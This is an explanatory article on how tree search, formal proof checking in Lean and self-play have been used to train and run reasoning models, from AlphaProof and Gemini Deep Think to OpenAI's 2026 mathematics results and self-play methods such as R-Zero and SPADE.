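The drawback is that nothing makes the model explore sensibly. DeepSeek reported that R1's reasoning sometimes gets stuck in a wrong line of argument. There is a little evidence of this outside mathematics too. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), models played a game in which they combined elements to discover new ones. R1 came close to human performance but did worse than OpenAI's o1. It tried more new combinations that failed than people or o1 did, without finding more that succeeded. The study covers only one game and R1 is an early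 reasoning model, so the result may be weak evidence about today's systems.

Running several chains at once makes up for some of this. R1 found the right answer at least once on 90.0% of AIME problems when given 64 attempts at each, and choosing the most common answer to each gave a score of 86.7%. Parallel attempts are like a tree that branches only at the root. They need no visit counts or value estimates for unfinished work, and a developer can run them on as many machines as are available. But they waste effort, because the attempts share no information and two may make the same mistake.

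A majority vote works only if the answers are short enough to compare. For an essay or a long program, a learned judge usually chooses among the candidates. This judge resembles AlphaGo's value network, but its task is easier when it scores only finished answers. Some methods also build a tree out of finished answers. Wei and colleagues describe LLaMA-Berry, in which each point in the tree is a complete solution and each branch is a rewritten version of it. This avoids scoring partial arguments, but the judge can still be wrong, and the more answers it compares, the more chances it has to score a bad one too highly.

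### Does a chain of thought count as search?

Patel suggested to Jang that language models may learn to do something like tree search by themselves, since they try an approach, back up and try another. Jang said this seemed true, but added that he doesn't work on reasoning. Graepel, however, thinks a long chain of thought is only more next-token prediction.

In 2024 John Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two ways of adding search to a language model they had trained on board games such as chess, Connect Four and Hex. In external search, a separate program ran Monte Carlo tree search and used the model to propose moves, predict the resulting positions and evaluate them. In internal search, the model, which had been trained on written records of searches, wrote out the branches and their values as text before giving its move. Both methods improved the model's play, and its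 chess reached grandmaster level.

A model that writes one token at a time can therefore carry out a search. Graepel describes the mechanism accurately, but that description doesn't settle what the mechanism can do. The experiment can't show that ordinary reasoning models do the same thing. Schultz's model learned a definite procedure in games where every position is exact and has a clear value. R1 received a reward for correct answers and developed whatever habits led to them. When it writes "wait" and starts again, it is considering an alternative, but it may drop a promising line for no good reason or never return to one it had set aside. AlphaZero's rule prevents both, because the bonus for a neglected move keeps growing until the program looks at it again.

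It is therefore reasonable to call R1's reasoning "search" in the broad sense of weighing alternatives before answering. But it isn't AlphaGo's algorithm, and there is no good reason to call it an adaptation of AlphaGo's search, because DeepSeek tried that kind of search separately, abandoned it, and got R1's backtracking from reinforcement learning.

### What the leading products run

R1 is an open model, so anyone can confirm that it answers questions without a tree search. There is little evidence about whether the leading commercial systems use one. In August 2025, Google released Deep Think, the Gemini mode for hard problems, to subscribers. Google described the method as parallel thinking, in which the model generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before it answers. That description fits parallel attempts with some exchange between them. It could also fit a tree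 search, but Google didn't mention a tree, value network or visit counts.

In March 2026, Hassabis still described combining Gemini with AlphaGo's search and planning as a future step. If anything, this suggests that the main Gemini models don't use a full AlphaGo-style search. Google would have good reason to mention it if they did, though it might also prefer to keep it secret.

Wei and colleagues distinguish between using search to answer one question, which leaves the model unchanged, and using it to produce training data, which changes the model permanently. A laboratory could run tree searches over mathematics problems for months, train a model on the best solutions and then sell a product that writes a single chain of thought. Even users with full access to the product would see no sign of the search. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published enough about their training data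 to show whether they do this.

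## Mathematics: from AlphaProof to general models

In 2024 Google DeepMind avoided much of what made DeepSeek's tree search fail. Its AlphaProof system applied AlphaZero's method to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. A year later, it returned to the contest with a Gemini model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language. These two results are the closest thing to a controlled comparison between AlphaZero's method and a general model, although the problems, the underlying models and probably the amount of computing all differed.

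### What Lean provides

AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe turning Lean into something like a board game. The position is a list of the facts available and the goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes this list. Lean either carries out the tactic or rejects it.

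Suppose the task is to prove that for every whole number $n$ there is a prime larger than $n$. A good opening tactic defines $p$ as the smallest factor of $n! + 1$ other than 1, where $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. If $n$ is 4, then $n! + 1$ is 25 and $p$ is 5. This leaves two goals, to show that $p$ is prime and that it is larger than $n$. When no goals remain, a core part of Lean called the kernel checks the whole proof.

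Every tactic therefore leads to an exact position, and the check on a finished proof is as reliable as Lean's kernel. Lean also makes it easier to handle rewordings of the same step, which waste a search's effort in ordinary language. If two tactics lead to positions that differ only in the names and order of the facts, AlphaProof merges them into one branch, so its visit counts mean much the same as they do in Go.

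Two difficulties remain. The first is that a tactic can contain any formula, so there is no fixed list of legal moves. AlphaProof's network proposes a few tactics at each position, and the search uses it to generate more at positions it keeps returning to. The second is that half-finished proofs are hard to judge, but each finished proof provides exact training data for judging them. In a proof of 12 tactics in a row, the starting position is 12 steps from the end, the next is 11, and so on.

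### How AlphaProof learns

AlphaProof uses a single network with 3 billion parameters to propose tactics and estimate how many more a proof needs. It gets a reward of −1 for each tactic, which favours short proofs. If a position splits into separate goals, only the longest branch counts. For example, if one goal needs three more tactics and another needs seven, the value is −7 instead of −10. This encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. The search gives priority to the part that looks hardest, because the proof fails if any part does.

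The rest of the search closely follows AlphaZero's rule for choosing moves, with the average value replaced by

$$Q = \gamma^{\,T-1}$$

where $T$ is the estimated number of tactics still needed and $\gamma$ is a constant below 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, a position one tactic from the end would score 1 and a position eleven tactics from the end would score 0.35. AlphaProof has no opponent and never has to commit to a move, so it keeps extending one tree until it finds a proof or runs out of computing time.

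Hubert and colleagues first trained AlphaProof's network to predict text, using about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Reinforcement learning started from this trained network rather than from random play.

The AlphaProof team also needed more problems, because people had written far too few in Lean. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a theorem prover needs a new statement each time. The team trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, often producing several versions of the same problem. It correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems. The errors did little harm, because a mistranslation was still a definite statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. The translation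 took about 100,000 TPU days (a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), compared with about 80,000 for the reinforcement learning.

During training, a scheduler favoured new problems and problems that AlphaProof had solved in some but not all recent attempts. Problems with such mixed results are also the ones GRPO can learn from. The team discarded failed attempts and trained the network on successful ones to predict the tactic at each step and the number of steps left.

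AlphaProof learns only from the tactics in finished proofs, much like DeepSeek's abandoned method, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from its search's visit counts. AlphaProof's success is therefore more likely due to Lean than to a better training target.

AlphaProof still got the cycle to work, which DeepSeek could not. As training went on, it solved more unseen problems and needed less search to do so. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations each, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more simulations.

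### Training on a single problem

AlphaProof's most unusual feature is that it can continue to train while working on a problem, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. Gemini writes variants of the problem in Lean, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. Promising variants serve as the starting point for more, over as many as 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands.
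2. A copy of AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove the variants and the original problem.
3. Each success adjusts the copy's network, which makes it better at problems of that kind.
4. The process stops when the copy proves the original problem or runs out of computing time.

The team tested this on 258 past Olympiad problems, leaving out geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates.

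| Method | Computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

In the first two rows, 360 times as much searching added about 11 percentage points on each test. Training on variants added about 15 more, but used up to a thousand times as much compute as the longer search. With the most compute, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

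AlphaProof was far ahead of other Lean provers at the time. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that mixes ordinary explanation with Lean code, solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems, while AlphaProof solved five times as many using two minutes of computing on one chip. The comparison is rough because Hubert and colleagues don't give a computing budget for the DeepSeek model.

### The 2024 Olympiad

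In July 2024, Google DeepMind tried AlphaProof on that year's six Olympiad problems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. One combinatorics problem was so awkward to express that they had not finished translating it after a day. In a side experiment, Gemini's automatic translation worked for the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve, so AlphaProof perhaps depended less on human translators than it seemed to.

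Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as finding all functions with a certain property, but Lean can only check a definite statement. The public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore proposed 500 candidate answers to each of these problems, which always included the right one. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest. It then trained for two to three days on variants of each problem.

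AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest problem in the contest, which only five contestants had solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry problem because Lean's library could not express many geometry questions. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a Gemini-based language model, which suggests extra points and lines to draw, with a program that works out their consequences. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 solved the problem 19 seconds after receiving the translated version.

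The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The score is comparable to those of human contestants, but they work under different conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems.

Gemini translated AlphaProof's training problems, guessed the answers and wrote the variants. So in 2024, the specialist system mostly used the general model, rather than the other way around.

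### Two gold-level results in 2025

A year later, the problems no longer had to be translated into a formal language. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of Gemini's Deep Think mode had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems. It worked from the official wording and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Olympiad officials graded the proofs as they would a student's and awarded 35 points, enough for gold.

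Google disclosed four things about how the system worked:

- Deep Think used parallel thinking, working on several solutions at once.
- Google had trained this version with "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that could use more data on problem solving, theorem proving and reasoning in many steps.
- The model had access to a selected collection of good solutions to mathematics problems.
- Its instructions included general hints for Olympiad problems.

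Deep Think was therefore a general model with special preparation for the contest. Google did not reveal the learning algorithm, the number of parallel attempts or the amount of computing power used. Deep Think's shorter time doesn't prove that it was more efficient than AlphaProof, because Google could have run it on more chips. The Olympiad's organisers confirmed that the answers were correct but did not examine the system.

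Luong and Lockhart did not mention AlphaGo. Nearly eight months later, Hassabis wrote in his anniversary essay that Deep Think's approach was "inspired by AlphaGo". He also called AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture and credited it with "laying the foundation" for Google's most capable general models, but did not say what that foundation was.

The staff lists support him to some extent. Lockhart, who helped coordinate the 2025 project, is also an author of the AlphaProof paper, as are several of the project's main contributors. One of them, Aja Huang, was a lead author of the original AlphaGo paper. But Thang Luong, who led the 2025 project, had already led work in 2024 on a natural-language system based on Gemini. Google DeepMind tested it on that year's Olympiad alongside AlphaProof and said only that the results "showed great promise". Deep Think may draw more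 on that 2024 system than on AlphaProof.

OpenAI's result is stronger evidence that a model could win gold without AlphaProof, because it came from an experimental general-purpose model without internet access, mathematical software or Lean. OpenAI announced the same score two days before Google. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on the sixth, as Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Three former Olympiad medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, so the marking was less official than Google's, but OpenAI published them for anyone to check.

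In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Alexander Wei and Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI described the method only in outline. They had trained the model with reinforcement learning and let it reason for hours instead of minutes, which brought surprisingly large gains. Hsu said they had also developed a general way to grade work that has no single right answer. This matters for written proofs, which, unlike numerical answers, can't be checked against an answer key. OpenAI appears to have made some progress on grading such work without Lean, though it has not published how.

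OpenAI may have used tree search to produce training data without saying so. But it did not have AlphaProof, and Google DeepMind published the full method only four months after both gold-level results.

### Research mathematics in 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and contestants can solve them with a fairly small set of ideas. By 2026, general models were producing results on questions mathematicians had not settled.

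In May OpenAI announced that one of its models had made a breakthrough on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. The model found an infinite family of better ones, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI said the model was general-purpose, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor "scaffolded to search through proof strategies", so by its account the model worked without a purpose-built search program around it.

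In August, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model produced ten more results. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reported that all ten came with complete Lean proofs. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its staff helped write the manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean, but the model came up with the arguments. Mathematicians who spoke to Scientific American found that the key step of one result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, an author of the later paper, still called it "creative and at the same time elementary".

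On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

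OpenAI has disclosed little about the method. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions included a result related to the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI released shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families, but not the prompts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the procedure included a tree search, a set of parallel attempts or a single long chain of thought.

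Checking has gone more slowly than publication. About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported three withdrawals within 24 hours. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that one of the three papers had a sign error, that the other two depended on that paper, and that OpenAI also revised 14 more. Checking the argument in Lean would have caught the sign error.

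Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expected most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop. If specialists can't follow a proof, a Lean check may be the only evidence that it is right.

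That evidence has limits, because Lean checks only the formal version. In September OpenAI published a proposed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a written paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge University found that the two did not match. Hansen still thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

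Lean also cannot show that a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI employees claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing solutions that the list's owner did not know about. Finding them was useful, but a Lean check would have passed them without showing that they already existed.

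On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced three more major results and tried a different way of checking them. One was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computing problems must take to solve. The disproof came with a Lean version. Inc. Russia reported that three specialists, two of whom had proposed the hypothesis in 1999, would coordinate the checking. The 1,147-page proof of a result in quantum physics stayed private while five physicists decided what to do with it.

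### Absorbed or overtaken?

Hassabis's account implies that general models incorporated AlphaProof's method. They may instead have overtaken it, reaching the same kind of result with a different method.

The public evidence suggests that Deep Think did not absorb AlphaProof in the sense of running the same algorithm. AlphaProof searched a tree of formal proof states in Lean and updated its own network while it worked on each problem. Google did not describe Deep Think, which worked in ordinary language, as doing either.

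Absorption through training data is more plausible. AlphaProof can produce large numbers of proofs that are certain to be correct, and Google trained Deep Think on theorem-proving data. If that data included AlphaProof's proofs, perhaps translated into ordinary language, then knowledge from AlphaProof did pass into the general model. Luong and Lockhart did not say where the data came from. Their "novel" training techniques might also come partly from AlphaProof, but any laboratory that already rewards correct answers could naturally think of rewarding correct proofs. OpenAI also trained a gold-level model with its own reinforcement learning.

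The record suggests that general models have overtaken tree search as a way of finding proofs, though the comparison was uneven. AlphaProof used a network of 3 billion parameters, while Deep Think benefited from another year of improvements to Gemini. Google has not published a test of AlphaProof's search with a network as capable as Deep Think's. The general models' better results may therefore come from their broader knowledge and larger training runs rather than from any weakness in the search.

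Lean has become more important. AlphaProof used it while searching for proofs, and each step had to pass Lean's check before the search could continue. OpenAI has mostly presented Lean as a way to check finished arguments. A developer could also use it to provide rewards when training a general model, though OpenAI has not said whether it does this.

Some researchers are now trying to combine the two approaches. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues tested agents that use language models to write Lean proofs for open research problems. Thomas Hubert, Aja Huang and several others from the AlphaProof team co-wrote the paper. Such agents could use a general model's wide knowledge to propose an argument and Lean to reject mistakes. Luong and Lockhart said in 2025 that Google was still developing AlphaProof, and that they expected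 agents combining fluent language with formal checking to become invaluable.

Google could settle much of the question about Gemini by training the same model twice, once with AlphaProof's proofs in the data and once without, and comparing the two versions' scores on new problems. It has not published such a test.

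## Self-play: what it needs, and what language models have made of it

AlphaZero never ran short of training material because it could always play a copy of itself, an opponent of about the right strength. AlphaProof had no opponent, so DeepMind had to supply it with about 80 million formal statements based on problems that people had written. If self-play worked as well for language models as it does for board games, developers could do without such collections. Several groups have tried it since 2025, mostly on small models, and with most of their methods, test scores rise at first and then stop improving.

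### What counts as self-play

In self-play, a system learns from opponents or tasks that it supplies itself, either through copies of itself or by playing two roles. The difficulty therefore changes as the system improves. For example, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so its opponent got better as it did.

Training a model on its own filtered answers lacks this feature. For example, DeepSeek had a model write about 600,000 correct solutions and trained R1 on them, but nothing in the procedure made the questions harder as the model improved. Self-grading lacks it too. A model that scores its own answers and learns from the scores has no opponent and no source of new tasks, and if it wrongly rates an answer as good, training makes that kind of answer more common.

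People don't always use the term "self-play" this strictly. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called self-play fine-tuning, which compares a model's answers with reference answers from an existing collection. That collection limits what the model can learn, so the method is very different from AlphaZero's training. Other methods combine genuine self-play with self-grading, which causes some of their problems.

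### Why it works in two-player zero-sum games

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching. If the game treats both players alike, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

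Rock-paper-scissors is a simple case. Count a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Playing rock then earns $s - p$ on average, because rock beats scissors and loses to paper. Paper earns $r - s$ and scissors earns $p - r$. A player who chooses each a third of the time earns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[(s-p) + (r-s) + (p-r)\big] = 0$$

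for any values of $r$, $p$ and $s$. Every other strategy has a weakness. Someone who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each will lose 0.25 points per round to an opponent who always plays paper.

This is why AlphaZero could learn without human games. In Go and chess, a program that gets close enough to an equilibrium strategy, and plays each side equally often, will at least roughly break even on average against any opponent, including humans whose games it has never seen. An equilibrium strategy doesn't necessarily exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

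The guarantee applies to the equilibrium, which self-play doesn't always reach. In rock-paper-scissors, two programs that each learn only to beat the other's latest strategy will cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever, although their average play can approach a third of each. In its self-play stage, AlphaGo played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which makes it harder for a program to do well by exploiting a single recent version.

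### Games of other kinds, and a hole in Go

With more than two players, or where the players share some interests, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a good result against strangers. Suppose two copies of a driving program learn on an empty island and settle on the left side of the road. This is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching, but they will do badly in a country where everyone drives on the right. A language model that learned to negotiate only by practicing with itself could similarly settle on conventions that no person shares. And many tasks people give language models, such as explaining a contract, have no opponent.

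Noam Brown, who built poker programs before he joined OpenAI, applied this argument to language models in October 2025. He wrote that self-play works so well in chess, Go and poker because they are two-player zero-sum games, and that it had produced few successes with language models because the real world is messier. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, gave Dwarkesh Patel a different reason the following month. Self-play had interested him as a way to make models using only computing power and no data. But he thought that agents competing with each other develop too narrow a set of skills, mainly negotiation, conflict and strategy.

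Even in Go, self-play has left programs with serious weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, the Go program that Eric Jang also used as an opponent. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it lost to human amateurs. Its best-known strategy is to let KataGo's stones form a ring, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

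This doesn't contradict von Neumann's theorem, because KataGo had not reached an equilibrium and had only become very strong in the positions that arose when it played itself. Its copies had the same blind spot, so they never exploited it. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024: training on hand-made examples of the ring positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. Self-play therefore made KataGo extraordinarily strong on average but didn't give it the security that an exact equilibrium would provide.

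### Text games: SPIRAL

If Sutskever is right, a language model that competes with itself should get better at competing and not at much else. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this in *SPIRAL*. They had language models play noughts and crosses, a negotiation game and three-card Kuhn poker, then measured whether the models had improved at mathematics and science questions.

One model plays both sides. At each turn it writes out its reasoning and then a move. At the end of the game, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1. The model learns with REINFORCE, as in AlphaGo's self-play stage, and there is no tree search.

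The main addition is a separate baseline for each side in each game. The method keeps a running average of each side's rewards and subtracts it before training. This matters because moving first in noughts and crosses is an advantage, so an average result for the first player is a good result for the second. Without separate baselines, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it wrote little more than its move, and its score on general reasoning questions fell from 44% to 40%. With them, that score rose from 40% to 47%.

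The table gives average percentage scores on eight tests, five of them in competition or school mathematics. The middle column is for models trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
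| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The surprising ten-point gain from three simple games appears only in the base models, which have had no post-training. The other two models, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. As in other short runs of reinforcement learning, part of the gain probably came from learning to format answers. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smaller Qwen model's score to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games.

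Formatting probably doesn't explain all of the gain. Imitating games should teach the same habits, but self-play beat imitation by 4.8 and 3.5 points on the two base models. The choice of opponent also mattered. A model trained against a fixed opponent, a small version of Gemini, went from winning no games to winning 62.5% of them, and its reasoning scores levelled off. In self-play, the model won about half its games against its own recent versions throughout training, as the method intends. Training against random moves made the reasoning scores collapse.

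Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort the models' reasoning into types. Late in training, case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72% of game transcripts and 71% of mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations, which are useful in poker, appeared in 78% of game transcripts but only 28% of mathematics solutions. These figures are consistent with habits carrying over from games, but they can't establish that the games produced those habits. SPIRAL is some evidence against Sutskever's view that competition teaches only narrow skills, but his doubt still largely applies to current systems because the gains were small in models that could already reason.

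### One role sets tasks and another solves them

In most self-play for language models, one role writes a task and the other tries to solve it, with no winner or loser. The task-setter gets a reward for tasks of suitable difficulty.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a single model in both roles, with tasks about short Python programs. For example, a program might reverse a list and drop the first item. The solver may have to predict the output for a given input, such as [2, 1] for [1, 2, 3]. It may have to find an input that produces a given output; for [2, 1], both [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 9] are correct. Or it may see several inputs and outputs and have to write a program that also works on examples it hasn't seen.

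Python runs each program the task-setter proposes to make sure it works, runs it again to make sure the output doesn't change, and later checks the solver's answer. The task-setter therefore doesn't need to supply the right answer to its own question.

If the solver succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts, the task-setter's reward is

$$r_{\text{Absolute Zero}} = \begin{cases} 1 - p & \text{if } 0 < p < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \end{cases}$$

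Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used two copies of a model, one to write questions, mainly in mathematics, and one to answer them. Their reward, before a penalty for repeating questions, is

$$r_{\text{R-Zero}} = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

| Share of attempts that succeed | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 |
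| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas give no reward for impossible or trivial tasks, from which GRPO also learns nothing. R-Zero's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, which is when each result is most informative. Absolute Zero's is highest for tasks that the solver only just manages, so a single lucky success can move a task from no reward to nearly the maximum.

A larger difference is what $p$ measures. R-Zero has no Python interpreter to check its answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. As *Learning What to Practice* (2026) makes clear, $p$ is then the share of attempts that agree with that answer, whether or not it is right. With ten attempts, $p$ is at least 0.1, even if every answer is different.

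This can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose the solver tries a question ten times and gives the right answer four times, the same wrong answer five times and a different wrong answer once. The vote picks the most common answer, which is wrong. Half the attempts agree with it, so the task-setter gets the full reward of 1 for an ideal question. The solver then learns to give that wrong answer more often.

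Both methods nevertheless produced clear gains. Absolute Zero raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code from 40.2% to 50.4%. The model's programming score rose from 56.6% to 61.6%, and its mathematics score from 23.9% to 39.1%. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems averaged 48.6%, but several models trained on mathematics problems scored higher than Absolute Zero's model in mathematics, reaching up to 45.8%. R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6% to 49.1%.

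*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement for one hard programming problem at a time, much as AlphaProof had trained on variants of a single Olympiad problem. For a problem about the greatest common divisors of groups of numbers, the task-setter wrote easier problems, such as finding the largest number that divides at least $K$ items in a list. It also wrote a solution to each, and running that solution produced the tests for the solver. Answers to the original problem were not checked until the evaluation.

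The method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 35 percentage points on a selection of hard problems, where the model could not test its answers before submitting them. It did not help with problems that the original model almost never solved. Like much reinforcement learning on fixed problems, this form of self-play mainly made the model reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

### Why the gains stall

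AlphaZero kept improving through hundreds of thousands of training steps. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that R-Zero typically levels off or gets worse after three rounds. In the paper's experiments, each round had only five training steps for the task-setter and 15 for the solver.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) blames drift and a loss of variety. A model drifts when it trains on its own wrong answers, as in the example of the wrong majority vote, and each round builds on the errors of the last. Variety declines because the task-setter gets no new information about the world, so it returns to the kinds of questions that have earned a reward before.

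Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's safeguard against repetition missed most of the repetition. R-Zero penalises questions in the same batch if their wording is similar. That penalty fell during training, which looked like progress, but questions increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds and required the same methods as one another. Comparing the wording won't show, for example, that a puzzle about the number of chickens and rabbits is the same problem as one about cars and wheels.

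Their fix, R-Diverse, has another model turn each question into a Python program that would solve it, with names such as "rabbits" replaced by plain variables. It compares these programs instead of the questions, keeps a record of all earlier rounds, and penalises the task-setter for setting problems similar to earlier ones. The solver also practises on some older questions so that it doesn't forget them. Performance with R-Diverse improved through all five rounds of training, and Qwen3-4B-Base reached an average of 52.6% in mathematics, compared with 49.1% for R-Zero.

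Yu and colleagues added human data instead. Their method, R-Few, shows the task-setter up to five human-written questions as examples and mixes some into the solver's training. The examples come from a random 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600 questions) of WebInstruct, a collection of questions from the web. The table gives average scores in percent on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Yu and colleagues took the figures for Absolute Zero and SPICE from another paper, so small differences from those two don't mean much.

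| Training | Material from outside | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python's verdicts | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few | 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | A large collection of documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner (no self-play) | All of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

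Human examples helped. With the larger model, self-play plus 5% of the data did slightly better than training on all the data without self-play. With the smaller model, ordinary training on all the questions still did much better. R-Few also changed how the solver's questions are selected, keeping those the solver answers correctly 30–70% of the time, so the human data may not account for all of R-Few's lead over R-Zero.

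*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), led by the same researchers as SPIRAL, goes further in this direction. It argues that a model playing both roles can't set tasks that go beyond what it already knows. The task-setter is therefore given documents from a large pretraining collection and a record of its earlier tasks. It writes complete environments in Python, each with a hint, in which the solver takes a series of actions and gets a response to each.

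The hint is used to measure difficulty. The solver tries the environment with and without it, and the task-setter's reward is based on the gap between the two success rates. If the solver succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, the gap is 0.6. There is no gap if the task is impossible even with the hint, or so easy that the solver doesn't need it. A large gap doesn't prove that a task is worth learning from, because a badly designed task could also produce one, for instance if the solver had to guess a password that only the hint revealed.

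On a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE beat the best method that used fixed environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning. It also improved the model's use of software tools by 5.7 points on one test and 13.9 on another. Liu and colleagues report that both the documents and the record of earlier tasks were critical to these results. The results are stronger evidence than the gains on base models of 4 or 8 billion parameters, because the model is larger and the comparison is with another form of reinforcement learning.

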